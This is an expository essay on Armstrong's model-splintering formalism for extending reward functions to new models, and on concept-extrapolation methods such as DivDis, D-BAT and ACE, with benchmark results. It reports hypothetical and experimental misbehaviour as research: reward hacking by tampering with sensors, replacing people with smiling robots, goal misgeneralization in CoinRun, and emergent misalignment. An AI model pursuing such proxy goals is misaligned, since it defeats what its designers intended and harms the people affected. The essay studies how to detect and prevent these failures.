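At that volume, the type of gas hardly affects the pressure. The ideal gas law predicts 0.985 atmospheres, and the new equation predicts 0.986 for helium and 0.981 for carbon dioxide. But if we squeeze the mole of gas into half a litre, the ideal gas law predicts 49 atmospheres, while the new equation predicts about 52 for helium and 39 for carbon dioxide.

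Suppose engineers who know only the ideal gas law build a machine to keep a gas at 27°C. In their model, T and PV/*nk* are the same quantity, so they have no reason to care which one the reward function refers to. In the new model the two can differ. A machine that measured temperature as PV/*nk* would heat the half-litre of carbon dioxide to about 81°C.

Armstrong's slides extend this series of models to bouncing atoms and then to quantum mechanics. In his 2022 interview with Filan, he explained that the old law may reappear exactly in the new model, as a statistical summary of what the atoms do. In that case we have only refined our understanding. More often the match is imperfect because the old model contained errors, as Newton's did. To cover such cases, he allows looser correspondences between models, with a measure of how much their predictions differ in typical environments.

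### Refactoring and the factory

Let R be a reward function on the old model. A *refactoring* of R is a reward function R* on the new model such that, for every *e** in E*₀,

R*(*e**) = R(*q*(*e**))

The new function must therefore give each familiar environment the same value as the old function did. But the equation doesn't restrict R* outside E*₀, where the environments have no counterpart in the old model.

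Armstrong's main example uses imaginary objects that he borrows from Yudkowsky. *Rubes* are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow in the dark. *Bleggs* are furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow in the dark.

Suppose a sorting machine learns from a batch of 100 rubes and 100 bleggs. Its model has only one feature, colour, and its reward is the number of red objects, which is 100. The machine then adds shape to its model. Every red object in training was a cube, so "count red objects" and "count cubes" are both refactorings of the old reward. The factory then sends it a new batch with 60 red cubes, 15 red eggs and 5 blue cubes.

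| Reward function | Training batch | New batch |
|---|---|---|
| Red objects | 100 | 75 |
| Cubes | 100 | 65 |
| Objects that are both red and cubes | 100 | 60 |
| Half the number of red objects plus half the number of cubes | 100 | 70 |
| Twice the number of cubes minus the number of red objects | 100 | 55 |

Any weighted sum of the two counts is a refactoring if the weights add up to one, and the last row shows that some weights can be negative. Armstrong gives a more elaborate example where an object scores 1 for being a cube, 0.5 for being smooth, 0.5 for not glowing and −1 for being red. A rube still scores 1 and a blegg 0, which matches the training labels.

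This function has the wrong sign for colour, but that may do no harm at first. If the machine can detect only that an object is red, it can use Q to infer that the object is probably a smooth cube that doesn't glow, and expect a score of 1. The inference fails once the usual correlations no longer hold. A furry red egg that glows would score −1, so a machine with this reward function would try to get rid of it, even though the original reward was for red objects.

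Adding features doesn't always cause a problem. If every environment with non-zero probability contains only rubes and bleggs, then every red object is a cube and every cube is red, so the two counts can never differ. Armstrong also considers a model with more shades of colour, where some rubes are reddish purple and some bleggs are bluish purple. The refactorings still agree, because each shade occurs in only one kind of object.

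The same definitions apply to features and to whole models. We can turn any feature into a reward function that is 1 when the feature's value lies in a chosen range and 0 otherwise. A refinement splinters the feature if it splinters one of these functions, and it splinters the model if it splinters any feature. Armstrong's example is "total rest mass" in the move from Newton to special relativity. Suppose the reward is 1 if the particles in a sealed box have a total rest mass of at least two electron masses. If an electron and a positron in the box turn into photons, the reward stays 1 if "total rest mass" means the rest mass of the whole system, but drops to 0 if it means the sum of the particles' rest masses.

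### Why a refactoring has to be natural

With the definition so far, almost any change would splinter a reward function. Armstrong imagines adding one ordinary rube to a world with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs. One refactoring of the old reward counts all red objects, and another counts all red objects except the new one. Both match the old reward in every old environment, but they conflict once the new rube is added. The reward would also splinter if the training batch stayed unchanged for a few more seconds, because a refactoring could treat those seconds as an exception.

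These exceptions resemble the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date was both green and grue, so we can't tell from the evidence alone which word to go on using.

Armstrong therefore restricts attention to *natural* refactorings, which must be simple to define using the new features but need only roughly match the old reward in familiar environments. A refinement splinters the reward function if natural refactorings conflict. "Count red objects" and "count cubes" are both simple, so the new batch splinters the reward. "Count red objects except the one that arrived last" is more complicated, so that alternative doesn't splinter the reward.

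Lewis's preference for natural properties similarly excludes contrived realizers. However, Lewis thought some properties really are more natural than others, whereas the simplicity of a refactoring depends on which features the new model contains.

Armstrong points out that it makes a big difference whether a model has the feature "temperature" or the feature "divergence from standard temperature". The second makes it very easy to define a reward for keeping things as they are. The features also need to be reasonably simple, or an exception could be built into a feature, and the reward function would look simple again. If splintering changes the "language", in the sense of *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff*, it can also change which descriptions are short, so the standard of simplicity may shift just when the agent has to apply it.

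Some exceptions are justified. A commenter on the original post imagined that the factory's manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The sorting machine should leave these alone, even though "sort every rube except the one in the case" is a less natural rule than "sort every rube".

Filan raised a similar problem with Armstrong, using the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that keeps getting longer. Any value could in principle reverse when the record reaches a certain length, so that someone might want a high bank balance until then and a low one afterwards. Armstrong agreed that models splinter all the time in this sense, but said that a real reversal should leave some trace in what the person says or does. Without one, we should ignore the possibility, as scientists ignore grue. The display case passes this test because the manager could explain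 why it is there.

Filan then compared two new features, the length of the blockchain and whether people are conscious. Both were constant or irrelevant in training, and ignoring either one gives an equally simple reward function, but whether people are conscious matters enormously while the length of the blockchain doesn't matter at all. Armstrong accepted that we use human judgement to tell them apart. This is a serious limitation, since simplicity was supposed to let a machine recognize natural continuations without asking a person about each one.

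### Measuring fit and conflict

Armstrong admits that the definition contains several vague terms, including "simply" and "approximately", and suggests replacing them with degrees. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a formula for how well a candidate reward function *r* fits the original R:

*f*(*r*) = exp(−*d*(*r*, R) − *c*(*r*))

Here *d* measures how much *r* departs from R on the training data, and *c* measures how complicated *r* is. Suppose "count red objects" and "count cubes" both match the training data exactly and each have a complexity of 1. Both then have a fit of *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37. If "count red objects except the last one" has a complexity of 8, its fit is about a thousand times smaller.

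The post then measures how much the candidates conflict. Let *m*(*r*) be the expected value of *r* if the AI does whatever maximizes *r*. The measure is

Σ *f*(*r*)*m*(*r*) − *m*(Σ *f*(*r*)*r*)

The first term is what the candidates would be worth if the AI could follow the best policy for each one separately. The second is what they are worth under the best single policy for all of them together. The difference is zero if one policy is best for every candidate.

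Suppose the machine can run either a paint shop, which produces 100 red objects and 20 cubes, or a moulding shop, which produces 20 red objects and 100 cubes. If we ignore the complicated candidate, the first term is 0.37 × 200, or about 74, and the second is 0.37 × 120, or about 44, so the conflict is about 29. If a third shop produces 95 of each, the second term rises to about 70 and the conflict falls to less than 4.

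The two counts still disagree about red eggs as much as before, but the machine no longer has to sacrifice much of one to get the other. The formula therefore measures how much the ambiguity matters for the machine's decisions, which is probably what a designer wants to know. The AI would treat a reward function as significantly splintered when the measure passed a threshold. The post doesn't specify the threshold, and a fixed number would be awkward because a factory that makes ten times as many objects has ten times as much conflict.

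### The order of the steps matters

If R* is a refactoring of R, then any refactoring of R* is also a refactoring of R. Natural refactoring doesn't always carry over usefully from one step to the next, because a sequence of small steps can hide a conflict that a single large step would reveal.

The sorting machine shows how this happens. It begins with the training batch and a model that contains only colour. If it moves to the new batch before adding any features, it finds 75 red objects, and the only natural continuation of its reward is to keep counting them. When it then learns about shapes, the model it is refining already covers the new batch, where the reward is 75 and the number of cubes is 65, so "count cubes" no longer fits. The machine finds no conflict at either step.

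If the machine instead goes straight from the training batch to a model that has both features and covers the new batch, it finds that both counts match the training reward but differ on the new batch. The people who labelled the training batch might have been thinking of colour or of shape. The step-by-step machine settled on colour only because it encountered the new objects before it could detect their shape.

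Armstrong advises looking for splintering by comparing the latest model directly with a model of the training environment, not with earlier refactorings. This can also reveal problems involving features nobody noticed during training. For example, a machine that learns to detect metals can re-examine the training batch and find that every rube contained palladium. If many later rubes contain vanadium, its training no longer determines what it should count, and the machine should detect this.

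To do this, the machine must still have its training data, in enough detail to show the new features. If it stored only a list of colours, it can't go back and check for palladium. It should also be allowed to learn from what has happened since training. If the manager has confirmed that red eggs count as rubes, this is new information about the reward and belongs with the training data, unlike a conclusion the machine reached by itself.

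Armstrong suggests using the same comparison to catch a machine that would control its own sensors instead of doing its job. Suppose its model contains five features of the objects themselves and five corresponding features of its detectors' output. In training, the two sets always agree. When the machine adopts a model where they can differ, its reward splinters, and the machine can use this to detect that "count rubes" and "count detector signals for rubes" have become different goals. Similarly, the SmartVault's reporter could report on the diamond or on what people would believe. Detecting the ambiguity would be useful there, but it wouldn't determine which goal the machine should pursue.

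### Preserving what the training data took for granted

A reward function learned from training data does not account for features that never varied in that data. For instance, an AI that learns its reward function by distinguishing happy people from sad people might replace them all with smiling robots, because its training examples included no robots and so gave no evidence against doing so.

Armstrong's remedy is to penalize environments that were improbable in the training model. If *e* is an environment and Q(*e*) is its probability, then log Q(*e*) is close to zero for common environments and very negative for rare ones. He combines it with the training reward R as follows:

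(max R − R(*e*)) × log Q(*e*)

where max R is the highest reward in the training environments. An AI that maximized this product would have a strong reason to avoid environments that are both unrewarding and unusual. But if the reward is already at its maximum, the first factor is zero, so the whole product is zero however strange the environment is.

The table shows the effect when happy people and sad people each have a probability of about 0.5 and smiling robots have a probability of one in a billion. It uses natural logarithms, and its last column replaces the product with the sum R(*e*) + 0.1 × log Q(*e*).

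| Environment | Training reward | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy people | 1 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Sad people | 0 | −0.69 | −0.07 |
| Smiling robots | 1 | 0 | −1.07 |

With the product, smiling robots are exactly as good as happy people, because the penalty disappears in the one case it was supposed to prevent. With the sum, the robots are worse than either kind of person.

Armstrong mentions an additive alternative, but the formula in his post adds a multiple of the product to R, so its penalty also disappears at the maximum. He presumably meant to add a multiple of log Q, as in the table, which avoids the problem.

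The product behaves even worse if the reward can rise above its training maximum. Suppose the sorting machine never saw more than 100 red objects in training and could now make 300. The first factor becomes −200. Since log Q is also negative, the product is positive and grows as the environment becomes less probable, so the machine would have a reason to make its surroundings as improbable as possible.

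The sum is safer, but both versions also penalize harmless changes. If the date is a feature, every environment after training has a probability of zero, and the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity. Armstrong suggests grouping similar environments and limiting the size of the penalty. He also suggests adding robots to the training data as negative examples, or listing features that may vary freely, such as the date. Similarly, designers could tell a medical AI that brain activity may vary independently of digestion, so it concentrates on the brain. He warns that each new freedom creates more ways for things to go wrong. Specifying these freedoms also requires designers to know which features matter, but the penalty was meant to protect the ones they hadn't thought of.

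### Imperfect models instead of an ideal one

Many approaches to AI safety begin with an ideal reasoner, such as AIXI with its list of all possible programs, and then look for a practical approximation. Armstrong recommends studying the step from one imperfect model to the next instead. One of his reasons is that nothing in the ideal reasoner's algorithm marks the moments when its goal might need review. When AIXI moves from classical to quantum physics, it shifts some weight from one set of programs to another, as it does after every observation.

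He also thinks the ideal is stricter than we need. If quantum mechanics is true, we don't need a goal that makes sense in every possible universe. If people remove most of the odd objects before the sorting machine receives them, the machine needs to handle only the few that get through, not to have a complete theory of rubes. For human values, he doubts there is an ideal to approximate, since nobody has yet described a complete system of morality that programmers could implement.

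The ideal might also be incomplete, because a list of all programs leaves out any universe whose physics no program can compute. An agent that relied on the list would have no hypothesis for such a universe. A method for moving between models could still apply there, because it doesn't depend on having a complete list.

Someone who prefers the ideal can reply that any successful transition looks, in hindsight, like ordinary updating within a larger set of hypotheses. Armstrong agrees but considers this misleading, because updating is easy once we have the missing feature, and the difficult part was discovering it and deciding how it should affect the goal. He told Filan that an agent's changes of value should be consistent with ordinary updating in retrospect, without requiring the agent to start with the full set of hypotheses.

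These are good reasons to study transitions, but the sorting machine shows a risk in relying on them alone. Each of its steps was reasonable, and together they settled a question its makers had left open. Comparing every model with the training environment helps, and it brings back a fixed reference point, though a much more modest one than an ideal model of everything.

Armstrong isn't certain that the formalism is useful except as an aid to thinking. He told Filan that he wrote it partly to assure himself that it could cover any change of ontology, however strange. Because it is so general, it is easy to construct toy examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. He thinks experiments are mostly what's needed to find out which kind of example real concepts resemble.

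### The dispute about being out of distribution

Armstrong presented splintering as a way to understand what happens when a system is out of distribution. A commenter thought the connection was weak, and gave the example of a classifier that learns from pictures of black cats and white dogs and then has to label a white cat. Like the wolf classifier, it is out of distribution without having refined its model. He therefore suggested that splintering is something a learning system does to itself, unlike being out of distribution, which happens to it.

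Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one situation might apply to the other. The commenter replied that the two problems call for different precautions, such as controlling the system's surroundings for one and changing how it learns for the other, but agreed that the remedies could be much the same once the problem had occurred, and mentioned switching the agent off. Armstrong answered that he was most interested in what the agent could do for itself, preferably without anyone switching it off.

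Armstrong's definitions cover the white cat. One type of refinement in his formalism keeps all the features and only enlarges the set of environments, and he gives moving from training to a wider test as an example. "Label black animals as cats" and "label cat-shaped animals as cats" agree on the old pictures but conflict on the picture of the white cat, so the reward splinters.

But this describes the situation from the outside. The classifier has no list of the environments where its model is valid, so nothing in it changes when the white cat appears, and nothing triggers a search for conflicting refactorings. The commenter noted that in most machine learning systems, from AIXI to ordinary neural networks, the set of features never changes and all learning happens within Q. A designer who wants the machine to find splintering by itself would therefore have to add a trigger for that search.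 The commenter also expected any such detector to miss a dangerous case sometimes. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree and only one part of a process that he hoped to automate.

### Six tasks, one of them central

The formalism mainly helps a search for the nearest realizer by testing whether that realizer is unique. De Blanc's algorithm could choose at random between two perfect maps without showing that there was a choice, whereas Armstrong defines splintering as the existence of more than one good continuation, where the continuations conflict. How an agent should then act is a separate question, and the options include caution and asking people.

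It also gives a **measure of closeness**, which combines simplicity and agreement with the training data. The weights are arbitrary, since the formula counts one unit of disagreement the same as one unit of complexity. Someone still has to set them, as in Papineau's proposal for weighting the assumptions in a theory.

The treatment of the threshold is less satisfactory. The conflict measure has a threshold for when a tie is serious, but Lewis also needed one for when the best candidate is too poor to count. In an earlier, more technical version of the definitions, Armstrong called a reward function splintered if it has no unique natural refactoring. This covers both a goal with two good continuations and a goal with none, such as producing phlogiston. Under Lewis's original rule, too, the term names nothing in either case. A designer would want to distinguish the two, because asking people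 to choose a continuation makes sense only if there is one.

We **state the role** only through the values that the old reward function assigns in its training environments, so two people who agree on the label for every rube, but for different reasons, have stated the same role. When we **produce candidates**, every function of the new features is a possible refactoring, and the formalism has no method for finding the natural ones.

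Finally, it assumes that the **other vocabulary** stays fixed, because designers must supply the map *q* and decide which new environments count as familiar. If they include red eggs in E*₀ and let *q* discard their shape, "count red objects" becomes the only correct refactoring by definition. The commenter who raised the white cat proposed a stricter way to keep some words fixed: define rewards using only sensor readings and motor commands, since these stay the same whenever the model changes. This would prevent that kind of splintering, but it would also bring back the problem of an AIXI that shows its own webcam pictures of diamonds.

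## Learning several extrapolations of one concept from data

Armstrong's definitions let us state that a reward function has several natural continuations, but they include no method for finding them. Since 2022, machine learning researchers have built algorithms that find them, at least when the task is to sort pictures or texts into two groups. These algorithms look for several rules that all fit the labelled examples but give different answers on new ones. A person can then pick the intended rule.

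### Diversify and Disambiguate

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced an algorithm called DivDis. In its running example, which resembles the wolves and foxes, every labelled cow is on grass and every labelled camel is on sand. Training several classifiers separately doesn't help much, because they all tend to learn the same simple rule.

DivDis also needs unlabelled pictures from the setting where the classifier will be used. Some of these show cows in deserts or camels in meadows. Infinitely many rules fit the labelled pictures, so DivDis treats two rules as the same if they give the same answers on all the unlabelled ones.

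The program is a neural network with a shared body and several *heads*. The body turns a picture into a list of numbers, and each head turns those numbers into its own answer. Training adjusts the whole network to minimize

Σ Error(*f*ᵢ) + λ₁ Σ Dependence(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) + λ₂ Σ Imbalance(*f*ᵢ)

Here *f*ᵢ is the *i*th head, the middle sum runs over all pairs of different heads, and engineers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The terms are:

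- **Error.** For each labelled picture, take the probability that the head gives to the correct label, and then take minus its logarithm. The error is the average of these numbers, and it is zero if the head is always right and certain.
- **Dependence.** This is D(*p*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)‖*p*(*y*ᵢ)*p*(*y*ⱼ)), where *y*ᵢ is head *i*'s answer on an unlabelled picture and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used. It measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's, and it is zero if the answers are statistically independent.
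- **Imbalance.** This is D(*p*(*y*ᵢ)‖*p*(*y*)), where *p*(*y*) is how often engineers expect each answer to occur. Without this term, a head could call every unlabelled picture a cow. Its answers would then be independent of any other head's, but useless.

If training rewarded the heads for disagreeing, one head could copy another's rule and reverse every answer on the unlabelled pictures, and both would still rely on the same feature. The table shows how the dependence term treats this case, assuming that the first head sorts by animal and that half of the unlabelled pictures show cows.

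| What the second head does on unlabelled pictures | Dependence if half of them show an animal on the unusual background | Dependence if a tenth of them do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts by animal as well | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Reverses the first head's answers | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Sorts by background | 0 | 0.53 bits |

If half of the pictures show the unusual combinations, the background rule gets the lowest possible score. If only a tenth do, the two correct rules usually give the same answer, so they are not independent. Training then favours a second head that disagrees with the first more often than it should.

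Once the heads differ, DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads disagree. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that labels the most of these correctly. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels. In one test, where each input was a handwritten digit next to a photograph of a car or truck, a single label was enough. They also showed that a person could sometimes choose a head without new labels, by looking at maps of which part of the picture each head used. The maps showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle.

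The main test used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. Lee and colleagues kept only the labelled pictures that showed water birds on water or land birds on land. They then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each method did worst. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent. Two networks trained separately scored 34.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing, because they relied on the background. Letting a person choose between those two networks raised the score only to 36.0 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from producing a better pair of candidates, not from the extra labels.

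When the misleading feature matched the training labels perfectly, DivDis did better with four labels from the new setting than two other methods did with 128. It reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on a large set of tissue images from a hospital that had contributed no labelled data, compared with 86.7 per cent for the next best method.

DivDis did less well on other tests. On a standard set of celebrity photographs, it scored 55.0 per cent on the hardest group. A rival method scored 81.1 per cent when engineers could tune it using labels for every group, but only 40.6 per cent when they couldn't. In another test, each input was a grid of four pictures, any of which could explain the labels. DivDis with four heads found the rule for handwritten digits with 99.4 per cent accuracy, but its best rule for the most difficult pictures was only 53.4 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

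### HappyFaces and the tank pictures

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, designed a similar test called HappyFaces, which it announced in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each picture shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled set, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled set contains all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, without being given the combination for any unlabelled picture.

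Either classifier could be the correct one, because the engineers might have wanted a program that recognizes emotions or one that reads text. An unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" is a good picture to ask them about, since their answer reveals which task they had in mind as well as the label for that picture.

The difficulty depends on the *mix rate*, the proportion of unlabelled pictures where the word and the expression conflict. At a mix rate of zero, the data provide no way to separate the word from the expression. Aligned AI measured the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers were more than 90 per cent accurate, and the average accuracy across mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent. It warned that mostly random behaviour could score 75 per cent. For example, two classifiers that both read the word would be right every time about the word and half the time about the expression.

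In the company's own tests, its algorithm scored 92.5 per cent at a mix rate of 10 per cent and averaged 90.3 per cent over the whole range. The company compared the algorithm with DivDis, which works best at a mix rate of about 50 per cent. Low mix rates matter because a machine that needs thousands of conflicting cases to find the ambiguity will already have made many mistakes. The company eventually wanted to detect the ambiguity from a single picture, or even from a picture the machine had only predicted.

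A commenter thought this tested clustering, or sorting unlabelled data into groups, more than generalization. A program could sort the pictures into four groups, use the labels to recognize smiling "HAPPY" faces and unsmiling "SAD" ones, and then assign the other two groups in both possible ways. Each assignment gives one of the required classifiers. The criticism is reasonable, since the designers had made sure that there were exactly two features, both easy to see. A programmer could even crop the pictures to separate the face from the word. Aligned AI considered that cheating, because it would use a person's knowledge of what the features were. The commenter replied that he would want a commercial safety product to contain such knowledge.

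In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman gave a more natural demonstration, based on an apocryphal story about a Pentagon program that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. They trained a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days, and it learned to tell them apart by brightness. Their algorithm then used less biased, unlabelled pictures to find a second rule. They displayed the pictures on which the two rules disagreed most, and the second rule turned out to detect tanks. The demonstration shows how a person might compare two rules that are hard to put into words, but it included no accuracy figures or details of the algorithm, which Aligned AI said would appear in a later paper.

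### The coin at the end of the level

These classifiers only sort pictures, but an agent also acts on what it has learned. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training but in a random place during testing. The agent still played competently, but it tended to run to the end of the level and miss the coin. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal.

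Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) to find both goals. Their experiment went as follows:

1. They trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end.
2. The ACE agent explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, moving mainly to the right, and saved what it saw in the first 50 time steps. It received no rewards there.
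3. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two possible reward functions. One was high when the agent reached the right-hand end, and the other when it reached the coin.
4. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each function and chose the coin.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

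They then tested each agent on 50,000 new levels. The baseline was a very simple program that kept moving or jumping to the right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent that maximized the average of both functions | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person chose the function | 71.70% |

The standard agent's small advantage over the baseline probably came from avoiding monsters. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to fetch the coin. The more than fourfold improvement that Armstrong and colleagues describe is in the margin over the baseline, which rose from 3.63 to 16.20 percentage points. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

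The title's claim that the problem is solved seems too strong. The ACE agents had extra practice in the new levels, and the comparison included no agent that practised there with the old goal of running right. It also included no agent trained on the true reward with the coin in random places, so we can't tell how close 71.70 per cent is to the best possible score. Sampling error is tiny with so many levels, but we can't tell from the results how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

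An independent team has replicated the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level went to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle. In the same experiments, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find them anywhere. This easy remedy only works if the designers know that position might matter, which ACE was supposed to discover.

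The figures for ACE come from the company itself. The algorithm was proprietary when the company published them, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment from the paper.

### Disagreeing only about some of the pictures

DivDis's code was public, so outsiders could test it. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with D-BAT, a related algorithm from *Agree to Disagree* (2022). D-BAT trains one classifier in the ordinary way, then a second that fits the same labels but disagrees with the first on the unlabelled data.

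Benoit and colleagues proved for a simple two-dimensional task, and confirmed with images, that DivDis and D-BAT suit different mix rates. DivDis found the right rule when the intended and misleading rules disagreed on half of the unlabelled data, and D-BAT did so when they disagreed on all of it. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other mix rates. Changing the number of heads or the weight on disagreement didn't make up for this.

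A later version of ACE is meant to avoid the problem by requiring disagreement on only some of the pictures. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues published the algorithm for classifiers in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). Users choose a minimum mix rate. If this is 10 per cent and there are 1,000 unlabelled faces, ACE looks for 50 that only the first head would call happy and 50 that only the second would.

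For each face, ACE multiplies the probabilities that the heads give to the two conflicting answers. If the first head gives a 0.6 chance of "happy" and the second gives 0.3, the score for "only the first head says happy" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The score for the opposite disagreement is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. ACE takes the 50 faces with the highest scores for each kind of disagreement and trains the heads to be more confident in those answers. It then recalculates the scores and repeats. It does not train the heads to disagree on the other 900 faces. In practice, the required number of faces starts at zero and rises gradually, so the heads begin with the clearest cases.

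If the minimum is no higher than the true mix rate, the correct pair of rules gets the best possible score. On six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10 per cent beat the other methods when the mix rate was 10 per cent, but did worse as the mix rate rose. With a minimum of 50 per cent, it beat them at mix rates of 50 per cent or more and did badly below that. ACE therefore replaces a fixed assumption about the mix rate with one that engineers can adjust. Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the right setting from the unlabelled data, but they chose its threshold after seeing the test results and call it somewhat ad hoc.

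They also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds data, which includes some birds on the unusual background. The numbers below are percentages.

| Method | Bird, average accuracy | Background, average accuracy | Bird, accuracy on the hardest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
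| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

For recognizing birds, the difference between DivDis and the better version of ACE is small compared with the variation between training runs. ACE's advantage is that its other head learned a much cleaner concept of the background, which matters if a person has to look at both candidates and work out what they are. Aligned AI partly funded this work too, and has a patent pending on the method.

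### Language models and later work

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on a problem much like the SmartVault. A language model has to judge whether an outcome is good, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, but the labels come from sensors. The sensors are always right in the labelled data, but someone may have tampered with them in the unlabelled data, where about 10 per cent of the apparent successes are fake.

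In this test, tampering can only make a bad outcome look good. If the heads disagree, the one that outputs "no" should be tracking the diamond rather than the sensor readings, so nobody has to provide extra labels. ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialized method on the diamond task. On a task with generated stories, it did worse than that method but clearly better than the other baselines. The specialized methods also used the unreliable sensor readings, which ACE did not need.

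This result is promising for a problem that looked intractable in theory, but the test was much easier than the worst case that Christiano and colleagues considered. The unlabelled data contained examples of successful tampering, and the experimenters knew which way tampering would distort the sensors. The language models were also small, with 350 million and one billion parameters.

Other recent research has mostly tried to identify misleading features without training several rival heads. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, relies on exceptions in the labelled data. In Waterbirds, only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on a background unusual for its type. A network learns most pictures by a shared rule but has to fit these exceptions one by one, so a small, fixed change to an exception is more likely to alter the network's answer. Kumar used this to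 find the exceptions and give them more weight, which raised accuracy on the hardest group from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent. Correct group labels would have raised it to 85.8 per cent. The method can't help if there are no exceptions, as in HappyFaces.

Some newer methods describe the candidates in words. *UNMASK* (2026) gives a language model batches of training texts without their labels and asks it for patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. Each suggestion comes with a short test that a computer can run on any text. A person can read these suggestions, which is better than having to compare unlabelled heads. But they are only surface patterns, so the method is better at finding rivals to rule out than at finding the intended concept.

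Finding a misleading feature doesn't guarantee that a network will stop using it. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a system that produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" from nearly 30,000 pictures of skin. Doctors sometimes place coloured patches next to a lesion, and in this collection the patches were associated with harmless lesions. The researchers removed pictures containing patches and retrained part of the classifier. Adding a patch to a picture of a malignant lesion changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one 74.9 per cent of the time before this change, and 59.9 per cent of the time afterwards.

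Another approach is to look for the concept inside a trained network. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a network's internal numbers to predict whether a concept is present. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that a probe can be very accurate while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept, so the problem of wolves on snow recurs inside the network. The experiments in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) are more encouraging. Probes identified concepts well until the correlation between the concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5, and one method remained reliable even when the correlation was complete. If that held more widely, designers might not have to wait for the features to separate, though the paper still advises concern about nearly complete correlations.

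Language models learn such shortcuts too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes an experiment with about 4,000 restaurant reviews, chosen so that reviews mentioning "ambiance" were always positive and the rest always negative. The model learned to predict a positive review whenever the word appeared. To test for this, the researchers prepared another 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern.

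Alignment researchers worry most about broader failures. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of preventing this and similar failures using only a small amount of alignment data, and found a consistent trade-off. These experiments concern how to steer a single model towards acceptable behaviour, whereas DivDis and ACE produce a set of rival concepts for people to choose from.

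### How the right concept can be missing

The heads can learn to separate two concepts only if the unlabelled data include examples on which the concepts disagree. Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy fell to chance as the mix rate approached zero. An AI that learned about happiness from pictures of people could not use this method to discover that smiling robots are ambiguous unless its data included robots. The method can detect an ambiguity once unusual cases appear, but it gives little protection against ambiguities that the AI's own actions would create.

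The heads can also disagree because of an irrelevant feature. Suppose that all the labelled faces in HappyFaces were photographed indoors and half of the unlabelled ones outdoors. One head classifies pictures by the word, while the other does the same indoors but gives the opposite answer outdoors. Both fit every label, they disagree on half of the unlabelled pictures, and each classifies half of the unlabelled pictures as happy. All three terms in the DivDis objective are therefore as low as they would be if the second head had learned to recognize smiles. ACE can't rule out this pair either, and Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads may disagree because of unrelated features.

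The second head has learned something much like Goodman's "grue". Unlike Armstrong's formalism, DivDis and ACE don't require a rule to be natural, so they depend on the network's own tendency to learn some rules more easily than others. This tendency varies a lot. Benoit and colleagues found gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between the best network design and the second best, and the best design differed between datasets.

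Which network is more accurate can also depend on the unlabelled data. In one experiment with D-BAT, the researchers kept the labelled data fixed and changed only the unlabelled pictures. A simple network's accuracy fell from 89.2 to 55.4 per cent, while a more elaborate network's rose from 56.7 to 77.0 per cent.

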